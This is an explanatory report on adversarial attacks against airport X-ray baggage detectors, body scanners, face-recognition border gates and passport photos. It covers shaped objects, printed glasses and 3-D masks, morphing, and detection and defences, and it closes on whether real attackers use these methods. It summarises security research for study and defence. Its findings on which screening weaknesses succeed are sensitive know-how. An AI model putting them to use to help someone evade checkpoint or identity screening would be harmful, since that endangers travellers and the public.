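The attack program simulated how a small object would look on a scanner, then used a detector's gradients to adjust the object's shape, much as earlier attackers had adjusted pixels. It also searched for an effective position, but it could not place the object over the prohibited item, since that would be ordinary concealment.

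In simulation, the researchers added such objects to a public set of X-ray images of bags containing knives and other cutters. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. For comparison, they tried plain objects without a calculated shape or position. The figures are mAP, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

| Detector | No added object | Plain objects | Calculated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
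| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

The detectors DOAM and LIM were designed specifically for X-ray images. Adding plain objects to a bag lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, presumably because any extra clutter makes a bag harder to read. Adding objects with calculated shapes and positions lowered the scores by 42 to 53 points, so most of that drop came from the calculated design. The comparison can't separate the effect of shape from that of position.

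On a second set of pictures, which included batteries, liquids and electronic devices, the calculated objects lowered the scores by 24 to 32 points, but laptop detection hardly declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the picture that the detector still has plenty of information when a small object is nearby.

A smuggler would not have the scanner's detector, so the more realistic test is model transfer, in which objects built using one detector are tried on another. In the simulated tests with cutters, the four detectors scored 71.1 on average without an attack, 22.0 when the attacker knew the detector, and 38.9 when the attacker had built the objects using one of the other three. The attack therefore kept about two thirds of its effect after transfer.

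That figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on commercial scanners. All four detectors used the same public network, VGG-16, to extract image features, and all were trained on the same images. A manufacturer's detector may use a different network and different training images. Attacks on road signs had also transferred well between research models, but most of them then failed on the rooftop.

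### Real objects in a real scanner

The researchers then printed 16 objects and packed them in boxes with belongings borrowed from staff and students. They scanned the boxes with a commercial machine of the kind used at railway stations and airports. They tested three placements: the best position their program found, the same position after small shifts and turns, and a random position.

| Detector | No added object | Best placement | After small shifts | Random placement |
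|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 33.2 | 51.0 | 76.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 75.6 |
| LIM | 96.2 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 77.3 |

At the best placement, the attack worked about as well on a real scanner as it did in simulation, where adding the same objects digitally gave scores of 27 to 30. But small shifts undid roughly 30% to 45% of the damage. Luggage moves on the way to the checkpoint, and the passenger doesn't control exactly how the bag lies when it is scanned.

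The random placements lowered the scores by 15 to 20 points. Ordinary clutter may explain some of that drop, since plain objects lowered them by up to 12 points in simulation, and the physical test had no plain objects for comparison. To find the best placement, an attacker would also need to know how the packed bag will look on an X-ray, because the search program started from such a picture.

A larger limit is that the attack test used only 80 pictures, or about 20 for each of the four kinds of cutter if they were evenly spread. If a detector finds 10 items out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The large drops at the best placement are too big to be chance, but the smaller differences between detectors mean little.

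The more important limit is that the attack wasn't tested on commercial detection software. The paper describes an attack on a commercial inspection system, but the manufacturer kept its detection software secret, so the researchers took pictures with the commercial scanner and ran them through research detectors they had trained themselves. The experiment shows that an attack using a shaped object survives real X-ray imaging, but not that any product on the market would miss a knife.

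A larger set of scans published with the paper partly addresses the concern about sample size. It contains 1,050 real scans of 210 arrangements of items, each scanned once normally and four times with added objects, at increasing levels of severity. In these tests, which also used a research detector, DOAM's score fell from 91.7 to 27.5 at the highest level.

### What a lower score means at a checkpoint

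Mean average precision is convenient for researchers, but a drop in it doesn't always mean that a checkpoint is less secure. The main attack counted as successful if it caused any wrong label. Calling a folding knife a straight knife would lower the detector's score, but either label would give an officer a reason to open the bag. The attack also produced many confident detections of things that weren't there. These lower the score too, but they would draw attention to the bag.

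Liu and colleagues also simulated a hiding attack, which tried to make DOAM treat prohibited items as background. It reduced mAP less than the main attack did, to 38.8 compared with 23.1, but it made DOAM miss more items, 1,632 compared with 1,274, in a test set of 1,776 pictures. A detection counted only if DOAM's confidence was at least 0.8. A scanner with a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed items but also raised more false alarms.

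The tests with printed objects report only average precision, so readers can't tell how many of the 80 pictures would have gone through without any alarm, which is what would matter to a smuggler.

### Defences

Training a detector on pictures that contain adversarial objects helped. Under the simulated attack, SSD scored 53.5 with this training and 19.2 without it, and it did no worse on clean pictures. With printed objects, a detector trained against the attack scored 59.2 under attack and 91.1 without one. Training on ordinary pixel-space attacks gave much less protection. On folding knives, for example, it produced a score of 20.2 under the simulated attack, compared with 55.8 for training on adversarial objects. The defence has to match the kind of change an attacker can make, and an attacker who knew about it might design objects to get around it.

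The team also trained a separate network to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, using objects made by an older method. It classified only 57% to 77% of the pictures correctly when tested on the new objects, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it fails to generalise. But when given one attacked and one clean picture, the network gave the attacked one the higher score 97% to 99% of the time. It could apparently tell them apart very well, but its cut-off for raising an alarm was in the wrong place. A manufacturer that had a few examples of the new objects could use them to adjust the cut-off.

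Before publishing, the researchers told two providers of X-ray inspection services and an airport user about the attack and recommended keeping human inspectors. They write that a real attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through because people also check the luggage.

### A second energy and a second view

Scanning with a second X-ray energy makes it harder to disguise one material as another, but it did not stop this attack. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists the X-Adv pictures as dual-energy. The scanner combined the two measurements into an ordinary colour picture before the detectors received it, so some of the information from the second energy may have been lost.

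In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) present a more recent detector meant to make better use of low- and high-energy information. It processes the two in separate branches and uses each to refine the other. They cite X-Adv as evidence that detectors need to be more robust, and their training goals include resistance to disturbances, but they report no test against X-Adv or any other adversarial attack.

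The detector starts from the same kind of colour picture as the others, not from two real energy measurements. It treats the red and green channels as a stand-in for low energy and the blue channel as a stand-in for high energy. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb and that scanners with unusual colour schemes may need a different one. The split raised mAP on clean pictures from 92.0 to 93.9. In a simpler test with no attack, where the detector only had to find threats without naming them, it missed 110 of 1,807 (about 6%) and raised 521 false alarms.

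Many scanners take one picture from above and another from the side, and an object that hides or confuses something in one view may not do so in the other. The grid of four blocks below shows how much the second view helps. Each number is the absorption, μx, in one block, and when a beam crosses several blocks, the scanner measures their sum.

| Top row | Bottom row | Each vertical beam | Each horizontal beam | Diagonal from top left |
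|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The three grids have different contents but look identical from above and from the side. Only the diagonal beam distinguishes them. Two views rule out many arrangements but not all, and each further angle rules out more.

### Computed tomography

A computed tomography (CT) scanner X-rays the bag from many directions and calculates how much radiation each small block of its volume absorbs. The software and the operator can then examine a knife separately from a laptop lying on top of it.

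CT also has an older defence against adversarial shapes, which is to compare the scanner's measurements with stored signatures of threat materials. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) describes this as the usual method at the time. A shape that disrupts a neural network's knife detection doesn't change the density of other items in the bag. The method suits explosives, which can take any form, better than knives and guns, which an operator or a network recognises largely by shape. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Nicholas Ortyl, an engineer at the equipment maker Leidos, writes that modern systems use deep learning where many earlier ones matched predefined signatures, and that people remain central to the final decision.

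CT doesn't necessarily make a neural network safe. It separates overlapping items, but the X-Adv objects did not work by covering the prohibited item, so separation doesn't remove the effect they exploited. A network's output on CT data still depends on an item's surroundings, and researchers have attacked networks for medical CT by editing the scans. CT may even remove one of the attacker's problems, because a solid object keeps the same three-dimensional shape however the bag lies on the belt.

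No published experiment appears to have tried a physical adversarial object on a dual-view or CT baggage detector. One reason is a lack of data. Of the 15 public datasets that Cani and colleagues list, only one has pairs of views, another, from the X-Adv team, has physical adversarial objects, and none consists of CT scans. According to Passenger Terminal Today, a US government programme manager said in August 2026 that few CT images of carry-on bags were available for training algorithms, and that developers had to pass vetting to see them. The Department of Homeland Security has now released 250 synthetic CT images.

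The same secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to build a surrogate model. It has also kept nearly everyone outside the industry from looking for an attack on CT, so the absence of a successful one is weak evidence that none would work.

How much this matters depends on where the scanner is. *Where are you hiding the pangolins?*, a review of screening methods for wildlife trafficking, notes that the law already requires CT for hold baggage in the United States and Europe. A long-running programme is also replacing two-dimensional machines with CT at US checkpoints, according to Biometric Update's *DHS secretary turns long-planned TSA upgrades into billion-dollar talking point*. But scanners are also used in post offices, stadiums, customs halls and government buildings, and Cani and colleagues write that the vast majority of X-ray screening equipment in use still takes single-view, two-dimensional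 images.

### Reaching the picture itself

All this assumes that the attacker can change only the bag. Someone who could alter the scanner's data could change the pixels directly, and X-ray physics would offer no protection. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) describes an attack that requires control of the image file. It uses a transparency layer in the file to make a person and an AI model receive different pictures. The examples included airport scans, but the targets were a chatbot and a question-answering model.

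A traveller doesn't have that control, but the risk is real. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Detection Equipment risk assessment* (2026), a European study of cybersecurity at borders, warns that the impact of cyber risks will grow as customs authorities connect detection equipment to larger computer systems, and that ports and airports are already much further along in doing so. An intruder who gained access through those systems might have simpler options than an adversarial example, such as replacing the image altogether.

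### What the software decides and what people decide

Airports want automation because they have so many bags to screen. The US Transportation Security Administration screens 4.8 million carry-on items and 1.1 million checked items a day, according to TSA figures, and it stopped more than 6,500 firearms in 2022, or roughly one for every 270,000 carry-on items. David Pekoske, then head of the agency, told Congress that officers might review well over 6 million images on a peak summer day and that tests had found constant reviewing very tiring, according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports*.

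AI for detecting prohibited items in carry-on bags had not yet been rolled out in April 2024, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). Two years later, the United States described such a system to a regional aviation meeting. ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) lists a deep-learning algorithm to find prohibited items in carry-on property, and AI that works with CT scanners to find threats other than explosives. It covers both current and planned uses and doesn't give the number of checkpoints that have either system.

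The agency wants officers to focus on bags that trigger an alarm and to keep making the difficult decisions. Its testers check that an algorithm responds to actual threats rather than irrelevant details. This is a sensible test for the weakness that adversarial objects exploit, but the paper doesn't mention testing with such objects.

European Commission (2023) rules brought software for detecting prohibited items into aviation security law. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) tests such products against a common standard, and in July ECAC (2026) listed two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, whose products both work with CT scanners for cabin baggage. SeeTrue (2026) and Smiths Detection (2026) both call the result a certification, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that the evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that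 national authorities decide what airports may use. SeeTrue had received Dutch national certification in April 2025.

Smiths Detection says the result clears the way for "alarm-only" screening, in which the operator looks only at bags the software has flagged. This would change how much a hiding attack could achieve. As an invented example, suppose the software normally flags 90% of knives, but only 30% when an adversarial object is in the bag. Suppose also that an operator recognises 95% of flagged knives and 80% of unflagged ones, and that the object doesn't mislead the operator.

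| Who looks at the picture | Knives found, no attack | Knives found, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sees every bag | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Operator sees only flagged bags | 85.5% | 28.5% |

A successful attack on the software makes a modest difference when an operator sees every bag, but it removes both checks when the operator sees only the bags the software flags. This alarm-only screening could still be better overall if it reduces operators' fatigue and lets them examine flagged bags more carefully, effects the example leaves out.

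Software already marks suspicious areas when hold baggage is screened for explosives, and screeners then inspect the bags that caused an alarm, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026). CASRA, a Swiss company that trains screeners, tested 51 professionals on 256 images of hold baggage, half of which contained a bomb. Those who could rotate and slice a three-dimensional image found more bombs than those who had two fixed views of the same quality, especially in cluttered bags, and raised no more false alarms. They did so without any working experience of three-dimensional screening of hold baggage.

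CT therefore gives the operator a better chance of catching the software's mistakes, as long as the operator sees the bag. An X-Adv object also appears as a solid shape on the screen, unlike the faint pixel changes that fooled photo classifiers. A screener might find it odd and ask for a search, or might take it for an ordinary item in a full suitcase. Liu and colleagues did not test how human screeners would respond.

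## Do they work on body scanners, face checks and identity photos?

Checkpoints screen passengers as well as bags. In a body scanner, passengers control only what they wear and carry. At a face check, they can also alter the face that the camera photographs. Some countries let passport applicants supply their own photos, which gives applicants as much control over the pixels as the MIT students had when they uploaded files to Cloud Vision.

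### Body scanners

US airports used the Rapiscan Secure 1000 from 2009 to 2013. The scanner swept a narrow X-ray beam across a person and measured the radiation that bounced back, producing images that showed objects under clothing. *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) was the first experimental evaluation of such a machine that was independent of the manufacturer and its customers. The researchers bought their scanner on eBay from a seller who had found it at a government surplus auction.

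The scanner worked well against people who took no special precautions. The operator could see guns, knives and blocks of explosive on the front or back of the body, as a government study of a prototype had found in 1991. Mowery and colleagues then studied how the machine worked and practised on it, as a determined smuggler might. They got firearms, knives and simulated explosives past it, and concluded that it gave weak protection against people who adapt to it.

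The Secure 1000 showed a human operator a grey image, 160 pixels wide and 480 high, and used no machine learning. The attacks therefore exploited the measurement itself. Any sensor gives the same reading for some scenes that differ in important ways, much as different bags can look identical in two X-ray views. Someone with access to a machine can search for those scenes. Airports had used the Secure 1000 in place of metal detectors, so there was no second type of sensor to detect what it missed. Mowery and colleagues suggested using both, which they expected to reduce the threat but not eliminate it.

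They also showed that malware on the operator's computer could remove contraband from the scanner's image, but they considered this pixel-space attack less practical than hiding the objects. Their machine dated from about 2006 and the airports had newer versions, so they concentrated on basic weaknesses that they suspected the newer ones shared.

US airports now use millimetre-wave scanners, which bounce radio waves off the body. Many of the attacks on the Secure 1000 don't apply directly to them. Software in these machines does the first reading and marks suspicious areas on a generic outline of a person. According to Mowery and colleagues, neither the manufacturers nor the agencies using body scanners had disclosed enough technical detail by 2014 for a rigorous independent evaluation. In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security published millimetre-wave scans of volunteers and offered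 $1.5 million in prizes for algorithms that could find the objects hidden on the volunteers. The contest tested the entrants' algorithms rather than the software in airport machines.

### How a face check works

At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and a neural network compares the picture with the photo stored in the passport. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, f(a) for the passport photo and f(b) for the live one. The software then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

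similarity = f(a) · f(b) / (|f(a)| × |f(b)|)

The gate opens if the similarity is above a threshold. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the passport photo gives (1, 0), a new photo of the same person gives (0.9, 0.44), and a photo of a stranger gives (0, 1). The similarity to the passport photo is 0.9 for the owner's new photo and 0 for the stranger's, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

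Researchers distinguish dodging, in which the attacker avoids being recognised, from impersonation, in which the attacker passes for a particular person. Dodging could help someone who is being sought with surveillance cameras. It achieves little at a border gate, where a traveller whose face doesn't match is normally sent to an officer. To use another person's passport, the attacker has to impersonate its owner.

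Many face checks also include a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is recording a real person rather than a photo, screen or mask. Passive checks only analyse the recording, while active ones require the user to do something, such as turn their head. Some systems add depth or infrared cameras.

### Printed glasses

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) shows why attacks that alter the pixels of a face image don't work outside the image file. Editing the image directly fooled a research network every time, with an average change of only 1.7 per face pixel on a 0-to-255 scale. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much.

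They therefore made much larger changes, but only to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6% of the picture. Their program searched for a smooth, printable pattern that worked across many photos, an approach also used in the later sticker attacks on road signs. Each print cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera. They had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. The last column counts only impersonations in which the network's confidence exceeded a threshold.

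| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C (larger frames) | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easy, but impersonation depended heavily on who was trying to pass for whom. The last column is the most relevant to a border gate, because a gate compares the traveller with one passport photo and can reject a poor match. These networks chose the most likely person from a short list, so without a threshold an attacker could succeed with a poor match if everyone else on the list matched even less well.

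### Newer attacks on recognition

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a grey forehead patch. They built it by adding soft blobs one at a time and keeping those that most reduced the similarity score of ArcFace, a public recognition model. This required about 10,000 queries and no knowledge of the model's internals. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the video frames, and FaceNet, a model not used to build the patch, did so in 92% to 99%.

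A comparison on image files suggests that FaceNet was fooled so often largely because it is easily confused when something covers part of the face, not because the attack transfers exceptionally well between models. Covering the forehead with a piece of a stranger's forehead, with no calculated pattern, fooled FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The calculated patch fooled FaceNet 86% of the time and ArcFace 81%, so the pattern accounts for most of the effect on ArcFace. The attack was also a dodging attack on research models, meaning it aimed to stop them from recognizing a person. It doesn't show that anyone could get through a gate with another person's passport.

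Flat accessories are also less effective against commercial systems, and liveness checks can detect them, according to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition. A printed pattern doesn't have the contours of a face, which a depth camera records, and it looks different from skin in infrared. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that attacks made for visible light carry over poorly to near-infrared cameras, though the attack it presents is designed for those cameras. This supports Morris's argument about richer data, at least against an attacker who has prepared for only one kind of camera.

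In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues got around these defences by 3-D printing part of a face. The attacker wore a coloured piece over the eyes and nose, so depth and infrared cameras recorded something much like a real face. They designed the piece with a statistical model that describes any face with a few hundred numbers. Adjusting those numbers, instead of moving thousands of points separately, kept the shape realistic and improved transfer. In a test on image files, pieces designed using ArcFace fooled a commercial recognition service 87% of the time, compared with 36% for a flat pattern made with expectation over transformation.

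They then tested printed pieces on products whose internals they didn't know. Across 50 attacker-victim pairs, four commercial liveness services each accepted the attacker 41 to 48 times. Two phones and two access-control systems, which combined recognition with liveness checks and had multiple sensors, accepted the attacker in 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts. The samples are too small to give exact rates, but the results are strong evidence that physical attacks can work on face-check products in use.

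It is less clear how much of the effect came from adversarial calculation. The program started from the victim's own features, so the finished piece may have worked partly as an ordinary disguise. An officer at a staffed passport desk might also notice that the traveler was wearing a plastic nose.

### Simpler tricks and liveness checks

Other attacks need no calculation, such as printing a face on a T-shirt. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites research in which advanced recognition systems were highly vulnerable to this attack, and general-purpose liveness checks detected it only moderately well.

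*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) adapted a 19th-century theatre illusion. An angled sheet of glass in front of the camera reflected a face from a tablet onto the face behind the glass. The blended picture matched the tablet face in five public recognition models, with varying success, and also got past liveness and morph detectors.

The liveness result is weaker than it sounds because the detectors were already failing at their basic task. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used faces on a laptop screen in place of live people. A good liveness check should reject a face on a screen, but these detectors rejected fewer than 7% of the pictures when there was no reflection.

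Commercial liveness checks vary widely in how well they detect attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a Homeland Security test of 18 systems, with results published in 2026. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the test's security threshold, while three of the six active ones did. The best passive system missed 1.7% of attacks. One active system missed none but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round, one system missed 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median miss rate was 2%.

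These tests covered remote identity checks done on a phone. An airport gate has its own camera and lighting, and staff may be watching, so its error rates could be quite different.

### Two people in one passport photo

A morph is a photo that blends the faces of two or more people. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain how it can defeat a border check. One person applies for a passport with a morph of themselves and an accomplice. The passport office sees a reasonable likeness and issues a genuine passport that either person can travel on.

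In the earlier example, suppose the two people's faces give (1, 0) and (0, 1). A morph halfway between them gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each face, so both people pass a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 would stop them, but it would also stop passport owners who have aged or whose photo is poor. If the accomplices look more alike, with a similarity of 0.3 between their faces, the morph's similarity to each rises to 0.81.

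Morphing lets an outsider edit the file, which removes the first reason for doubting that image attacks matter outside the laboratory. The applicant supplies an altered two-dimensional image, and the passport office puts it into the system. At the border, the accomplice shows the camera a real, unaltered face. A liveness check can't catch this, because the person is alive and the deception is in the reference photo.

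A morph fits the broad definition of an adversarial example, but someone making one needs no gradients, queries or surrogate model, and can use an ordinary phone app. The morph still works after being printed and scanned. It resembles both of the people whose faces were blended, so it can fool a border guard as well as a network.

This may explain why better recognition hasn't solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports NIST results presented in May 2026. Over seven years, leading developers' algorithms had become much less likely to reject genuine matches, but only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all.

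Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. German federal police found one in a British passport in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Germany to mandate biometric photos for documents*. Ngan and Grother write that ordinary border and immigration work, not detection software, uncovered the known cases.

### Detecting morphs

A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a known genuine one, such as a picture taken at the border gate. The figures below are NIST's August 2025 results for the best detectors.

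| Detector | Morphs detected |
|---|---|
| Single image, familiar morphing software | Up to 100%, with 1% false alarms |
| Single image, unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72% to 90% |

In July 2020, Ngan, Grother and colleagues reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs (photos that blend different people's faces) when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos. The main exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own software. Even this detector did much worse on pictures that had been printed and scanned, as happens with applications sent by post.

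False alarms still limit what an airport can do with a detector. The leading differential detector that NIST described in May 2026 would catch about 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 out of a million travellers carry a passport with a morphed photo. The detector would flag 72 of them, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in 140 would be correct. Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

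Ngan and Grother write that a gate with a morph detector will reject more genuine travellers, so the operator might loosen the face-matching threshold to keep queues short. That would make it easier for ordinary impostors to get through. The operator could instead skip the morph check for passports from countries that take applicants' photos under supervision.

### Keeping altered photos out

Ngan and Grother think stopping morphs before they enter the system is more effective. A passport office can photograph applicants itself or accept pictures only from trusted photographers and equipment. When someone renews a passport, the office can also search its database for a second person who resembles the new photo. At the border, fingerprints or iris images can expose an accomplice whose face matches the photo, because officials usually collect them in person.

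Germany no longer lets applicants bring their own identity photos, and the government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives morphing as the reason. Since 1 May 2025, with some exceptions, authorities have taken the pictures on their own premises or received them from photo studios over a secure connection, according to the Berlin Immigration Office's *Digital passport photos for residence documents* (2025).

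This blocks the easiest way to get a morphed photo into a new German document, but Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* still describes morphing as a major challenge. German passports issued under the old rules can be valid for up to ten years, and border gates also have to handle passports from countries where applicants still supply their own photos.

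## Would a real attacker use such an attack, and has anyone?

Researchers attack a sign reader to find out how it fails, but a saboteur wants a crash and a smuggler wants to get a knife on board, so both will presumably choose the easiest method that works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences neglected this. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped develop the fast gradient sign method.

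### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and ask which rules match a real threat. They first consider the attacker's goal, which may require one particular wrong label or just any mistake. If the attacker can reach that goal without causing a labelling error, the game has probably left out something important about the system's security.

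It matters what the attacker knows and also who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Most papers on defences assume that the defender moves first and has to withstand whatever someone invents later. Both can happen on the road. A new sticker on a pole may fool every passing car at first, but the carmaker can then photograph it and train against it.

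Gilmer and colleagues then sort attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit, and look for a real example of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that people wouldn't find suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
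| Any input with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Well over fifty papers on defences had used rules close to those in the top row. Under these rules, the attacker gets a random image and can make only small changes to its pixels. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product whose attackers would need the change to be unnoticeable, and couldn't find one.

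A smuggler has to follow two of the other rules, because the bag must contain the knife and look ordinary to an officer. The calculated objects in the X-ray experiments were meant to meet the first requirement, but nobody tested whether an officer would find them suspicious.

### Knocking over the stop sign

The most common example in the papers was a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light, from any angle and on every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

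Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), work out when resistance to attacks is worth the accuracy it usually costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the resistant model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and, in the simplest case, that all mistakes cost the same. The resistant model is then the better choice only if

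z < A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If only one road sign in a million is altered, that limit falls to about 0.0001 points. These figures assume that every error does equal harm, which is unrealistic for a stop sign because an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction. But even if a misreading caused by an attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit with one altered sign in a million would be only about 0.1 points.

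*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on US military systems by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, also concludes that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide an object. Among other reasons, they argue that attackers need to know a lot about the target, but their own experiment gives this only limited support. An attacker with full knowledge of a simple image classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one with neither the training data nor the right network design still cut it to 18%.

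### Why someone might still alter the sign

Someone will probably report a fallen stop sign because it is conspicuous, but a sign with a few stickers still works for human drivers and may stay up for months. The researchers behind the sticker attack had this in mind, and Schneier (2017), in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, quotes their statement that the changes "mimic vandalism or art." Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they object to treating invisibility as a requirement.

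An attacker can also use an altered sign to target only machines, whereas a missing sign endangers everybody. That would suit someone with a grudge against a robotaxi company. A reader of Schneier's post quoted a 1997 Washington Post report about three friends who stole road signs after a night of drinking. Soon afterwards, a car drove through an intersection where the stop sign was missing, and a truck hit the car, killing three teenagers.

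Goodfellow disagreed with part of his co-authors' argument, and the paper includes his view. He thought the number of inputs that fool a model usually matters less than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. Many people can reuse one person's work to exploit such an error, which could affect every car in a fleet if they all run the same software.

This reply has limits. In the rooftop tests of production cars, most of the published patterns failed on cars they weren't designed for. Wide copying also helps the defender. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write that once people detect an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial.

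Attacks can also be useful as tests even if no criminal uses them, because they reveal mistakes that ordinary test images miss. Gilmer and colleagues agree, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. But they also show that a single test may cover little. They tested a digit-reading network that had the best available defence against small pixel changes. When they altered only the background of each picture, leaving the digit readable, the network got every picture wrong. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six attempts.

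### What attackers do instead

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concluded, much as Gilmer and colleagues had, that unsophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to defend against. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

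They then examined web pages from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these differed from anything in its training data. The researchers found tricks that had been known for decades in a small subset of the rest. The sample excludes any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate. Phishing is also much easier to repeat than an attack on a road sign or a checkpoint.

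Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that takes the least money and effort, but researchers rarely measure either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. It is therefore plausible, but unmeasured, that putting a bag over a road sign takes less of both than calculating a sticker to fool the car.

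In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that attackers still overwhelmingly preferred methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, and had not made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a model. They rely partly on Apruzzese and colleagues' work, so their paper is not fully independent confirmation.

### Recorded cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research using a calculated adversarial pattern against a self-driving car or a baggage scanner. The successful attacks on production cars, such as the false-sign posters and McAfee's tape, were demonstrations by researchers. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight prominent attacks, in fields such as spam filtering and face recognition, that had been described as practical or real-world. They found that many had taken place only in a laboratory or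 would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

People do interfere with robotaxis, but with simpler tools than adversarial images. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that encouraged people to place traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the car treats the cone as a construction hazard it can't pass. The protesters succeed at the system level without fooling the recognition model, since the cone is real.

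According to Cuthbertson's article, a man in Denver has allegedly blocked Waymo's cars with his own car, surrounded them with cones and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times since September 2026. Prosecutors declined to file charges. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, a man in San Francisco grabbed a Waymo's bumper in May of that year, and the car reportedly stayed where it was while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside.

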